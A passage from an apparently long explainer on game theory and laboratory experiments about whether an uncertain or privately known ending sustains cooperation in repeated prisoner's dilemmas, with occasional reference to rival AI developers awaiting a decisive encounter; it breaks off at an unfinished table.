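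Players can also sustain cooperation despite a deadline if they doubt that the end will come. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the game will end within ten rounds, with each round equally likely to be the last, and a 50% chance that it will never end. The chance of stopping rises from 5% in round 1 to about 9% in round 10, and then drops to zero. Players who reach round 10 still have a 91% chance of continuing, and they know that the game won't end after that. Backward induction can't start because no round is certain to be the last.

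Even a small doubt about whether the game will ever end can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose two players value each round at 90% of the one before. If they are certain the game will end, with a 60% chance of ending after each round, the product of continuation probability and patience is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, well below the 0.5 needed for steady cooperation. If the game never ends, however, they would lose 18 points by defecting, so believing there is just over a 5% chance of this is enough to make steady cooperation an equilibrium. For rivals awaiting a decisive encounter, a modest chance that it never happens may support more restraint than any amount of uncertainty about its date.

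A quiet stretch should reassure them only if the encounter could have happened during it. The calculation above assumes that if an end was coming, it had a 10% chance of arriving in every round, including the first. But if a decisive encounter becomes possible only once AI systems reach some level of capability, quiet years before that point are no evidence that it isn't coming.

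## Who knows when the end is coming

So far, both players have had the same information about when the game will end, but real rivals often don't. One may learn that the end is near while the other suspects nothing, or each may learn it without realising that the other has too. Backward induction can fail in both situations because it requires something close to common knowledge of the end date, which players can lack even if both know the date.

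### Two players with different numbers

In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) ran an experiment in which both players could be sure the game would end soon but had no agreed latest date. Each player privately received a number. The two numbers were always five apart, and the higher one was the length of the game. Neither player knew who had the higher number, and each had reason to think it was equally likely to be either of them.

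If Ann's number is 20, Bob's is either 15, in which case the game will last 20 rounds, or 25, in which case it will last 25. She is therefore certain that it will end by round 25. But if Bob has 25, he thinks the game might last 30 rounds, because Ann might have 30. And if she had 30, she would think it might last 35. This chain of suspicions can be extended past any round, so there is no round from which backward induction can start.

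With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until certain that the current round is the last, unless the other defects first. Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds, so that Ann has 20 and Bob has 15. Bob learns the true length when round 16 begins. He plans to defect in round 20, but he still cooperates in round 19 so that Ann will cooperate in round 20. Cooperating in round 19 and defecting in round 20 earns him 8 points, while defecting in both would earn him 6.

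Ann can foresee this danger, and her best chance to avoid it is to defect in round 19. That would earn her 6 points from then on if the game lasts 20 rounds and 11 if it lasts 25, or 8.5 on average. If she sticks to the plan, she earns only 3 points in the shorter game, but in the longer one she discovers the true length first and earns 23. Her average is 13, so she cooperates. She would do so even if she thought the longer game had only a 20% chance.

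Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium here, so the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach. In the experiment, many players cooperated beyond the round given by their own number, as the cooperative equilibrium requires. This is only modest support for the theory, since people also cooperate for much of a game with a known last round.

Game theorists had shown by 1987 that private information about the number of rounds can make cooperation an equilibrium in a finite game. For most relationships, private information is a more plausible assumption than the older one that the players have no idea how long the game will last.

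### How little doubt is enough

Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* that cooperation can survive with far less doubt than this. More generally, even when players are extremely close to common knowledge of the number of rounds, they can approximate any outcome the folk theorem allows in games with no last round.

Neyman describes the departure from common knowledge as small in three senses, which are easiest to follow in a game of about 1,000 rounds:

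- The players are always nearly right about the length. Their estimates are never wrong by more than a fixed number of rounds. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, an earlier version of the paper, the margin is a single round.
- They are almost always exactly right, and almost always know a good deal about each other's knowledge. If the chance of an exception is 1%, then in the other 99% of cases both know the exact length, both know that both know it, and so on for about ten levels.
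- The length itself hardly varies. Its deviation from the expected number of rounds is exponentially small.

Each level of "knows that the other knows" extends backward induction only about one round further back. Ten levels, which is more than most people could follow, rule out cooperation near the end of the game but leave some 990 earlier rounds unaffected.

Very remote possibilities can also keep cooperation going. In the game with two numbers, suppose that each possible length is a quarter as likely as the one five rounds shorter. The game then has its shortest possible length 75% of the time, and fewer than one game in a million runs at least 50 rounds longer than that. Each player still gives a 20% chance to the longer of the two lengths that fit its own number, which is just enough for cooperation.

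Such remote possibilities sustain cooperation here, although they destroyed it in Benoît and Krishna's example. Neyman's theorem is no more believable as a prediction about people, but it shows that the case for defecting from round 1 depends on an assumption that is unlikely to hold exactly for real players.

### When each player knows only its own exit date

In the games above, one event ends the relationship for both players. But many relationships end because one side leaves, and that side often knows in advance when it will. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models a partnership in which each player knows from the start when it will leave, but not when its partner will. Each therefore knows a date by which the partnership must be over.

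In every round, each partner either works or shirks. Working lowers the worker's payoff by P and raises the partner's by a larger amount, R. If both work, each gets R − P, and if both shirk, each gets nothing. If only one works, the shirker gets R and the worker loses P.

Both players have the same constant chance of leaving after each round, and their exit dates are independent. Salmi uses δ for the chance that a given player stays another round, so the partnership continues with probability δ². The players follow a trigger strategy in which they work until someone shirks, except that each player shirks in their own last round.

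The hardest test comes in a player's second-to-last round. Suppose that P is 1 and R is 3. Working costs the player 1 point now. In return, the partner may work in the next round, which would be worth 3 points. That happens only if the partner isn't leaving in this round or the next, which has probability δ². Working is therefore worthwhile if 3δ² is at least 1, or, in general, if

δ² ≥ P/R.

This player knows that the next round will be its last, but its partner doesn't, so cooperation doesn't unravel. The condition is the same as it would be if neither player knew any exit date. If both dates were public, the players would shirk from the start.

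Salmi notes that the two conditions would differ if shirking were more tempting against a partner who works. This is true of the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Repeating Salmi's calculation with those payoffs gives a threshold of about 0.41 for the continuation probability, compared with 0.5 when nobody knows any dates, so private knowledge of the end can make cooperation slightly easier.

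### When both players may be leaving together

Exit dates are often linked. For instance, two colleagues may both lose their jobs when their employer closes. Salmi models this with a probability α that the two dates are identical. Otherwise they are independent, as before.

A player in its second-to-last round now has to consider that the partner may be in the same position and about to shirk regardless. This is more likely than α alone suggests. If the dates were independent, the partner would probably have had about an even chance of leaving earlier, so the fact that it is still there is evidence that the dates coincide. When δ is close to 1, the chance that they differ is

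(1 − α)/(1 + α).

If α is 0.4, this comes to about 43%. With P at 1 and R at 3, working then brings an expected benefit of about 1.3 points for a cost of 1. If α is 0.6, the chance is only 25% and the expected benefit is 0.75 points, so the player shirks and cooperation unravels. The simple trigger strategy can be an equilibrium only if

α < (R − P)/(R + P),

which is 0.5 in this example.

Above that level, the players can still cooperate if they start to randomise between working and shirking as their own exit dates approach. A partner with the same exit date might shirk at this stage, so each round in which the partner works makes a later date more likely. The players become more optimistic about each other just when they would otherwise give up. The probabilities must make each player indifferent between working and shirking. Salmi proves that such probabilities exist for any α below 1,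 as long as the chance of leaving in any one round is small enough. The number of rounds in which players randomise stays limited as the partnership gets longer, so the average payoff approaches R − P, the payoff from working all the time.

In a variant of the model, a single event ends the partnership for both players. Each has an independent chance of learning the date in advance, and a player who doesn't learn it keeps working unless the other shirks. Under Salmi's equations, with P at 1 and R at 3, players who know the date can cooperate fully until a few rounds before the end. If each is 90% sure that the other also knows the date, they start to randomise four rounds before the last. At 99% they start eight rounds before it, and at 99.9% twelve, so each tenfold reduction in doubt adds only about four rounds.

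Cooperation can also survive when only one player is unsure. In another variant, only Ann is going to leave, and Bob has probably heard that she is. Ann keeps working because Bob may not have heard. If he has, he still has a reason to work for a while, so that she keeps thinking he may not know.

These strategies require players to randomise with precise probabilities and draw the right conclusions from each other's behaviour, which few people or organisations could do. As with Neyman's theorem, it is safer to conclude that cooperation can survive near-certainty about the end than that it usually will.

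### Public and private warnings

How players learn about the end can therefore matter more than how much they learn. If a partnership will last exactly 100 rounds and someone announces this to both players together at the start, backward induction leads them to shirk in all 100. If each instead receives a private message and is 99% sure that the other has too, they can cooperate fully for 91 rounds. This assumes that a player without a message would expect the partnership to last long enough to be worth working for. Salmi concludes that an employer planning a reorganisation may do less damage to teamwork by telling people privately than by announcing it publicly.

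Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study games in which all players receive the same information about the game's length as they play. Most of their results concern zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. For a broad class of these games, the average payoff per round approaches the same limit as the expected length grows, whatever public information the players receive. Neyman and Sorin note that private information about the length leads to significantly different results.

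In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a public warning of the end, cooperation stops at the warning. Suppose the warning always comes ten rounds before the game stops and has a 5% chance of arriving after any given round. Once it comes, both players defect for the rest of the game, regardless of what either did before. Until then, they are in the same position as players whose game has a 5% chance of stopping after each round. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they can cooperate until the warning, which takes 20 rounds on average to arrive. With a longer warning period, they would lose more rounds of cooperation at the end, but the earlier rounds would be unaffected. If both knew a date by which the warning had to come, however, cooperation would unravel backward from that date.

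Private knowledge of exit dates helps cooperation only while it stays private. Salmi suggests that the result could fail if players learned each other's exit dates as time passed, because they would have to start randomising earlier and earlier. This could happen to rivals who spy on each other, or to AI companies that all follow the same public forecasts.

In most of these equilibria, the partner that reaches its exit date first shirks, and the other works for nothing. In Salmi's model the uninformed player loses only P, the amount it gives up by working for one round, so the risk is tolerable. A player could lose far more if it failed to recognise a decisive encounter that its rival had recognised.

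### Doubt about the other player

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved the earlier result about players who might be facing tit for tat. The result holds even if both players know which round is last. In their model, one player, Column, thinks the other, Row, is almost certainly rational but has a small chance of being able to play only tit for tat.

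A tit for tat player never defects first, so if Row does, it becomes common knowledge that Row is rational, and both players defect from then on. A rational Row therefore has a reason to imitate tit for tat for most of a long game.

Column has a reason to cooperate too. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, 100 rounds remain, and Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is the tit for tat player. Column could cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Row is playing tit for tat, Column earns 200 points more than it would from mutual defection. If not, Column loses at most 1 point. The expected gain is at least 19 points, so even a fairly small chance that Row is playing tit for tat can make cooperation worthwhile when many rounds remain.

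Kreps and colleagues prove that the total number of rounds in which anyone defects can't exceed a limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With these payoffs and a 10% doubt, their proof guarantees that Row will play tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1% doubt, the threshold is 602 rounds. The proof therefore guarantees nothing in a ten-round game, but its limits are loose, and cooperation could last much longer than it guarantees. In one of their examples, the proof allows defection in the last ten rounds, although the players should defect only in the final one.

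Cooperation can also continue when both players know that Row isn't really a tit for tat player, as long as this isn't common knowledge. If Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row can keep playing tit for tat in the hope that Column is fooled, and Column can act as if fooled because it benefits too. The same holds if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that Row knows.

In one respect this result is stronger than those about unknown dates. An unknown date makes cooperation possible, but it leaves permanent defection as an equilibrium too. With the tit for tat doubt, every equilibrium of a long enough game involves cooperation in most rounds. (Kreps and colleagues use a version of equilibrium that requires sensible choices and beliefs at every point in the game.)

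However, much depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also examine players who think there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Cooperation is then possible only if both players have this doubt, and even then some equilibria have no long-run cooperation.

Doubt about the other player also can't sustain cooperation in the last round, whereas an unknown end date can, because a player who doesn't realise the round is the last may still cooperate. This is a considerable advantage for rivals who worry mainly about one final, decisive encounter.

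The model seems to describe behaviour in finite games fairly well. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in an experiment and found that it predicted players' choices well.

### Players who choose not to know

If knowing the end is harmful, players might do better not to find out. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) gave 384 participants at a laboratory in Jena this choice. They all knew that each game would last between 7 and 17 rounds, and before it began they could ask to learn the exact number. On average, 22% preferred not to know.

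In some sessions each player's choice took effect on its own, while in others a request was granted only if both players made it. As a result, both players knew the length in some pairs, only one did in others, and neither did in the rest. The table shows how often the pairs cooperated at the end.

| Who knew the length | Cooperation in the second-to-last round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
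| Both players | 38% | 14% |
| One player | 29% | 18% |
| Neither player | 33% | 30% |

Pairs who didn't know the game's length avoided the usual last-round collapse in cooperation. When only one player knew it, that player was significantly less likely than the uninformed partner to cooperate in the last round, which is broadly consistent with Salmi's model.

The experiment is not a clean test of the theory, though. Everyone knew that the game couldn't go beyond round 17, so perfectly rational players would have defected throughout, whether or not they knew the exact length. Also, very few pairs had two players who didn't know the length, and many of those players had chosen not to know. Bruttel and colleagues suspect that people who make this choice are more trusting in general.

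Uninformed pairs cooperated more than the others in the first round, but after round 4, before the game could have ended, they fell behind pairs in which both players knew the length. This later gap was not statistically significant, but it cancelled out the benefit at the end, and uninformed pairs earned no more overall. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that uninformed players grew afraid of being exploited in the last round and defected early to protect themselves.

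## Experiments comparing fixed and random endings

To test whether an unknown last round helps people cooperate, experimenters need a game whose end nobody can predict, even though every laboratory session has to end. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual solution in *Equilibrium Behavior and Repeated Play of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1978). They told players the probability of another round and used it to determine at random when the game ended.

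The early results were inconclusive. In the 1978 experiment, 19% of participants cooperated in the first round when the continuation probability was 0.105, 30% when it was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895. But when Murnighan and Roth (1983) tried twelve sets of payoffs in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, the corresponding figures were 18%, 37% and 29%, with less cooperation at 0.895 than at 0.5.

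Dal Bó (2002), in the working paper *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, criticises the methods of both experiments. The other player was the experimenter, who followed tit for tat or grim trigger. Participants knew this in 1978, but Murnighan and Roth told the 1983 participants that they were playing each other. Points also didn't convert into money. Instead, the best player in 1978 won $10, and the top two scorers in each 1983 session won $40 and $20. Someone competing for a prize wants to outscore the others, and has little reason to help a partner who is competing for it too.

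Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.895 also lengthens the average game from two rounds to between nine and ten. People tend to cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is last, so an increase in cooperation might have had nothing to do with the uncertain ending.

### Games with the same average length

Dal Bó solved this problem in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), the published version of the working paper, by comparing games with random endings to games with fixed endings and the same expected length. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played anonymously through computers and earned a dollar for every 200 points.

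In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives an average of one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, everyone knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Students played up to ten games of each length and never met the same partner twice. Dal Bó also arranged the pairings so that a student's actions in one game could not affect how later partners behaved.

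A four-round game and a random game with a continuation probability of 0.75 have the same expected length. A general tendency to cooperate more in longer games should therefore affect both equally, so any difference in the first round must come from the way the games end. This assumes that students understand the odds. In a separate experiment, Dal Bó found that 93% of students estimated the length of a random game correctly or too low, so overestimates can't explain extra cooperation.

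The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games of each type, when students were still learning.

| Type of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

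Compared with a fixed four-round game, a random ending after an average of four rounds raised cooperation by 12 percentage points in round 1 and 24 points in round 4. In the last round of the fixed game, students cooperated about as rarely as in single encounters, where the rate was 9% or 10%. Students who reached round 4 of the random game still expected to play four rounds, counting that one. Cooperation in the random game fell to 25% by round 7 but recovered to 31% by round 12. Dal Bó attributes the recovery partly to students ending their punishments of earlier defections.

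The gap grew with experience, though not steadily. In the first game of each type, students cooperated in 40% of all choices in the longer random games and 32% in the four-round games. In the second and third games, they cooperated slightly more in the four-round games. By the seventh, the rates were 44% in the random games and 16% in the four-round games, as students gradually learned to cooperate somewhat more when they didn't know which round was last and to defect when they did.

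Dal Bó also tested whether students responded to the threshold for cooperation, using two sets of payoffs.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 65 each | 75 each |
| One defects on a cooperator | 100 for the defector, 10 for the cooperator | 100 for the defector, 10 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 35 each | 45 each |
| Continuation probability needed for grim trigger | 0.54 | 0.45 |

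A continuation probability of 0.5 is just too low for mutual cooperation with the first set and just high enough with the second. Both students cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. In single encounters, where the theory predicts no cooperation with either set, the second set had slightly less mutual cooperation than the first, so a general preference for the second set is unlikely to explain the difference.

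These results are good evidence that an uncertain ending can increase cooperation, and that it does so partly for the reason the theory gives. However, more than half of the students still defected in the first round of the longer random games, where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium with both sets of payoffs. Cooperation also depended heavily on what the students had just played. When the continuation probability was 0.5, they cooperated 38% of the time after the longer random games, but only 15% after single encounters.

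Economics students cooperated less than others in the fixed games and single encounters, but not significantly less in random games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. This is consistent with their being better at recognising when they had nothing to gain later from cooperating. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who choose to study economics may differ in other ways.

### When each pair plays only one long game

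Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a much smaller effect. They had 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play a single long game in fixed pairs, with ten pairs for each of four endings. They told one group the game would last exactly 22 rounds and the other three that it would last at least 22. After that, the game would continue with probability 1/6 for one of the three, continue with probability 5/6 for another, and end at an undisclosed point for the third. The table shows how often students cooperated in the first 22 rounds.

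| What students knew about the ending | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 42% |
| At least 22 rounds, nothing more | 51% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 1/6 chance of each further round | 60% |
| At least 22 rounds, then a 5/6 chance of each further round | 61% |

With the payoffs that Normann and Wallace used, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the probability of continuing is at least 0.31. The 5/6 chance met this condition and the 1/6 chance did not, yet the two groups behaved almost identically. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The one clear effect of a known ending was that cooperation fell over the last three rounds, with no comparable fall in the other groups.

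The experiment was too small to show that the ending made no difference. Cooperation differed by almost 20 percentage points between the first and last groups, but in both groups some pairs cooperated nearly all the time and others hardly at all. With only ten pairs in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that large.

The random draws also began only after round 22. This made the groups easier to compare, since every pair had the same minimum number of rounds, but it meant that the ending was far off for everyone during most of the game. In contrast, Dal Bó's students faced a possible ending after the first round.

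Students also had no chance to learn from one game to the next. In *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation*, Normann and Wallace (2012) suggest that people may need to play a repeated game several times before backward induction has much influence on them. Dal Bó's results only partly fit this. When games lasted four rounds on average, cooperation differed little or not at all between fixed and random endings in the first three games. But when games lasted two rounds on average, students cooperated more from the first game if the ending was random.

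Reinhard Selten and two colleagues raised a more basic objection to all such experiments in 1997, arguing that nobody can create an endless game in a laboratory. Participants know that the session has to end eventually, so backward induction should apply even when dice determine the last round. But if students treated randomly ending games as games with a known limit, random endings should not have increased cooperation as they did in Dal Bó's experiment.

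### When players can react within a second or two

The clearest result in the opposite direction comes from *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015). The 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch between cooperation and defection up to six times a second by touching a screen. Each player earned 1 point a second while both cooperated and nothing while both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 2 points a second and the cooperator lost 2.

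Some students played games that lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others played games that ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average. Each student played 23 games, always with a new partner. The table shows the average share of time students spent cooperating.

| Average length | Fixed ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63% | 52% |
| 60 seconds | 66% | 67% |

In the short games, students cooperated significantly more when they knew exactly when the game would end. Knowing this made no significant difference in the long games.

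Cooperation still collapsed in games with a known ending, but only in the final seconds. The collapse came later as students gained experience, whereas players in games with separate rounds usually learn to defect earlier. In the first six 60-second games, pairs who had been cooperating stopped for good about 18 seconds before the end, on average. In the last five, they stopped about 7 seconds before the end. In the 20-second games, this time fell from about 7 seconds to 4.

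Bigoni and colleagues think a known ending does little harm here because players can react quickly. A player who defects gains only until the other notices and responds, and there is no final round in which the other has to move without seeing the defection. They cite an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, who also used 60-second games. When players could move only eight times in each game, they cooperated less than half as much as when they could move almost continuously.

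This explains why a known ending might do no harm, but not why a random ending would reduce cooperation. To explain that, Bigoni and colleagues look at how students learned. A student who defected from the start usually faced retaliation after about a second and a half, and gained about 3 points. Two students who cooperated throughout would have earned more than that in any game longer than three seconds. But with an average length of 20 seconds, about one random game in seven ends within three seconds, and in those games defecting from the start earns more.

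A student who played a few very short games might therefore conclude that defection was a good strategy. Students in all groups moved towards a strategy of cooperating until the other player defected, but those in short random games did so more slowly. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that by the last five games, about 15% of students in short random games still defected from the start, compared with 1% to 7% in the other three groups.

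Independent evidence supports this explanation. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) added random variation to the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that players became much worse at learning to cooperate, even though they could see exactly what their partners had done.

A random ending makes games vary in length and makes each game's length unpredictable. To separate these effects, Bigoni and colleagues ran another group whose games had the same lengths as the short random games, but told students the length of each game before it began. These students cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 63% in games of exactly 20 seconds and 52% in the random games. They also cooperated at the very start of 78% of games, compared with 66% for students who didn't know the length. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that both variation and unpredictability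 reduced cooperation, and that unpredictability mattered more. The raw averages for time spent cooperating don't support this ranking, but the figures for the start of each game do, as do averages adjusted for differences between the students.

The results are consistent with the theory, under which cooperation is possible but not guaranteed in the random games. But they limit what one can conclude from Dal Bó's experiment. An uncertain ending helps most when a known one would let someone defect without facing retaliation. If each side can see what the other is doing and respond before much harm is done, there is little opportunity to do this, and uncertainty may simply make it harder to learn that cooperation pays. Bigoni and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold when players can't observe each other perfectly. The findings would also be a poor guide to a conflict in which the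 first strike prevents any retaliation.

### How quickly a known ending destroys cooperation

If people learn to anticipate a known ending, cooperation should break down earlier in the game as they gain experience. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that players did begin to defect earlier with experience, but Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that they began later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why these results differed.

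In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, always with a known ending. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. With the "easy" payoffs, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. With the "difficult" payoffs, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator earned 5.

One way to compare these games is by how confident a player must be that the other is following grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be the better of those two strategies. In an easy game with four rounds, two grim trigger players earn 204 points each, while a player who always defects against grim trigger earns 180. Grim trigger therefore earns 24 more points than always defecting if the other player also follows grim trigger. It earns 17 fewer if the other always defects,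 so a player needs to be at least 17/(17 + 24), or about 41%, confident that the other is following grim trigger. The table gives this threshold for each type of game, along with how often students cooperated.

| Type of game | Confidence needed | Round 1, games 1–15 | Round 1, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
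| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle games, one with four rounds and one with eight, would require the same confidence. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, though the eight-round game should have had more if people cooperate in long games because they can't follow backward induction through many steps. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it, while the risk of trusting a defector stays the same.

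In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose with experience, which looks like the opposite of unravelling. Embrey and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how students played. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, they settled on cooperating until a particular round and then defecting for good, unless the other player defected first. This pattern fitted 57% of students' sequences of choices in their first game and 89% in their last. As it became more common, students defected less in the opening rounds.

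Once students had settled on this pattern, cooperation began to unravel from the end, as backward induction suggests. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten games. At that pace, cooperation would take dozens of games to unravel back to the first round.

To see what might happen with more experience, Embrey and colleagues modelled how each student revised expectations about other players and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a long time, although it was still slowly declining after 1,000 games. In the other three types of game, it soon fell below 10%. When the simulated students from the easy eight-round game played for the difficult payoffs instead, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The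 speed of unravelling seems to depend much more on the payoffs than on who is playing.

A known ending can therefore do almost no harm to cooperation for a long time if cooperation is valuable and being exploited once causes only a small loss. If a single betrayal causes a large loss, a known ending can damage cooperation quickly, especially in a short relationship. An uncertain ending can help more in the second case, provided that the continuation probability is high enough to support cooperation.

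### What players expect from each other near the end

Behaviour alone can't show whether people who cooperate in fixed games are thinking about the ending. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) therefore asked students how likely the other player was to cooperate in each round. One group played games of exactly eight rounds, and another played games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, which last eight rounds on average. Aoyagi and colleagues chose payoffs that they expected to produce similar round 1 cooperation in both games, so that they could compare people who had behaved the same way so far.

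The working-paper version of *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2021) reports what students expected after both players had cooperated for the first seven rounds. In the fixed game, students put the chance that the other would cooperate in round 8 below 60% on average. In the random game, they put it above 95%. Both groups had seen the same behaviour from their partners, but students in the fixed game knew that round 8 was the last and expected many partners to defect.

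These expectations were fairly accurate and didn't simply reflect past experience, since more than a third of students had a sequence of moves in their final game that they had never seen before. But students in the fixed game were slightly too optimistic about the last few rounds. Given what others did, about 80% of them would have earned more with a less cooperative strategy than the one that best suited their own beliefs. Aoyagi and colleagues think this optimism helps to explain why cooperation unravels so slowly. Doubt about the other player's type, which can also sustain cooperation in fixed games, would work in a similar way if it made players expect more cooperation than they got.

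In the random game, students were slightly too pessimistic at the beginning. Their expectations still differed widely after much practice, and most chose strategies that made sense given what they expected. Students did not come to share an expectation of cooperation, even though the random ending removed the reason to expect betrayal in a particular round.

People may also try to guess an ending that they can't predict. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play randomly ending games against a computer that they knew would follow grim trigger, so they had no doubt about how it would respond and no reason to be generous to it. Even so, no more than 3% of students behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts. A substantial minority gambled on when the game would end. This is a mistake when the chance of stopping is constant, because the incentives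 are the same in every round. A random ending may therefore not stop someone from defecting if they believe they can sense that the end is near.

### What small, equal stakes leave untested

In the main comparisons, experimenters changed the ending but kept the payoffs the same, so they could measure the ending's effect much more directly than by observing real rivals. But the stakes were tiny. In Dal Bó's experiment, a student who defected on a cooperator gained at most 17.5 cents in that round. With millions of dollars at stake, some people might be more careful about betraying a partner and others more tempted to do it.

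Every round also had the same payoffs, and the ending itself brought neither a prize nor a loss, so these experiments can't show how people would behave if the last encounter were worth a thousand times as much as the others, or if the winner could prevent any later retaliation. Players couldn't hasten or delay the ending either, as rivals in a real conflict often can.

Most of the random games also had odds that everyone knew. The group closest to real uncertainty, in Normann and Wallace's study, knew only that the game would last at least 22 rounds. They cooperated 51% of the time, between the rates for known and random endings, but the experimenters could not know how long each student believed the game would last. Results from one type of game also may not fully apply to others. Krockow, Colman and Pulford (2018) point out that earlier research on random endings focused narrowly on repeated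 prisoner's dilemmas, and their experiment uses a different game.

The largest effects in Dal Bó's experiment appeared after students had played several games. Rivals facing a single decisive encounter won't have had that practice. If they behave like beginners, a known end date may harm cooperation less than the theory suggests, and hiding the date may also help less. But governments and large companies can hire people to reason through the last round in advance, so they might behave like experienced players the first time.

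## Why cooperation often fails even when the future is long enough

When the chance of another round is exactly 0.5, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, but if a player has even a slight doubt that the other is following grim trigger, defecting has the higher expected payoff. Such doubt is reasonable, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium and the players may have no way to agree on which equilibrium to play. Game theorists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, and it can stop people from cooperating even in games that will probably last a long time.

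### How doubt raises the threshold

Suppose a player thinks that the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect in every round. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player can expect these totals:

| | Other follows grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Follow grim trigger | 3/(1 − δ) | δ/(1 − δ) |
| Always defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 1/(1 − δ) |

Since the odds are even, grim trigger is at least as good if its row adds up to at least as much as the other row. Multiplying both sums by 1 − δ gives

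3 + δ ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ + 1,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Above this level, cooperation is "risk dominant", a term that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988 for a strategy that does best against an opponent who is equally likely to play either of two strategies. Using tit for tat instead of grim trigger gives the same threshold.

The payoff for being exploited, which is 0 here, plays no part in the 0.5 threshold. That calculation assumes that the other player will cooperate, so nobody ever cooperates alone. But a player who is unsure of the other has to consider that possibility. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The two thresholds, which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give in an equivalent form, are

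- cooperation is possible: δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)
- cooperation is risk dominant: δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

If a player who cooperated alone lost 15 points instead of getting 0, cooperation would still be possible from δ = 0.5 but risk dominant only from δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.75, a player would need to be 80% confident that the other was following grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with 20% in the original game.

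The experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette survey include both games, with payoffs in the same proportions and a δ of 0.75. In the original game, about half of the participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In the version with the large loss, at most one of 20 did. That group was small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

### What students learned over dozens of games

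People might still learn to trust each other with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested this in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* with 266 students at New York University, each of whom played between 23 and 77 games of indefinite length. A student earned 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation earned 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round was 50% or 75%, with both values fixed throughout a session.

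The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round. "Confidence needed" is again how sure a student had to be that the other student was following grim trigger. Cooperation is risk dominant when this confidence is below 50%.

| Points for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first game | Cooperation in all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
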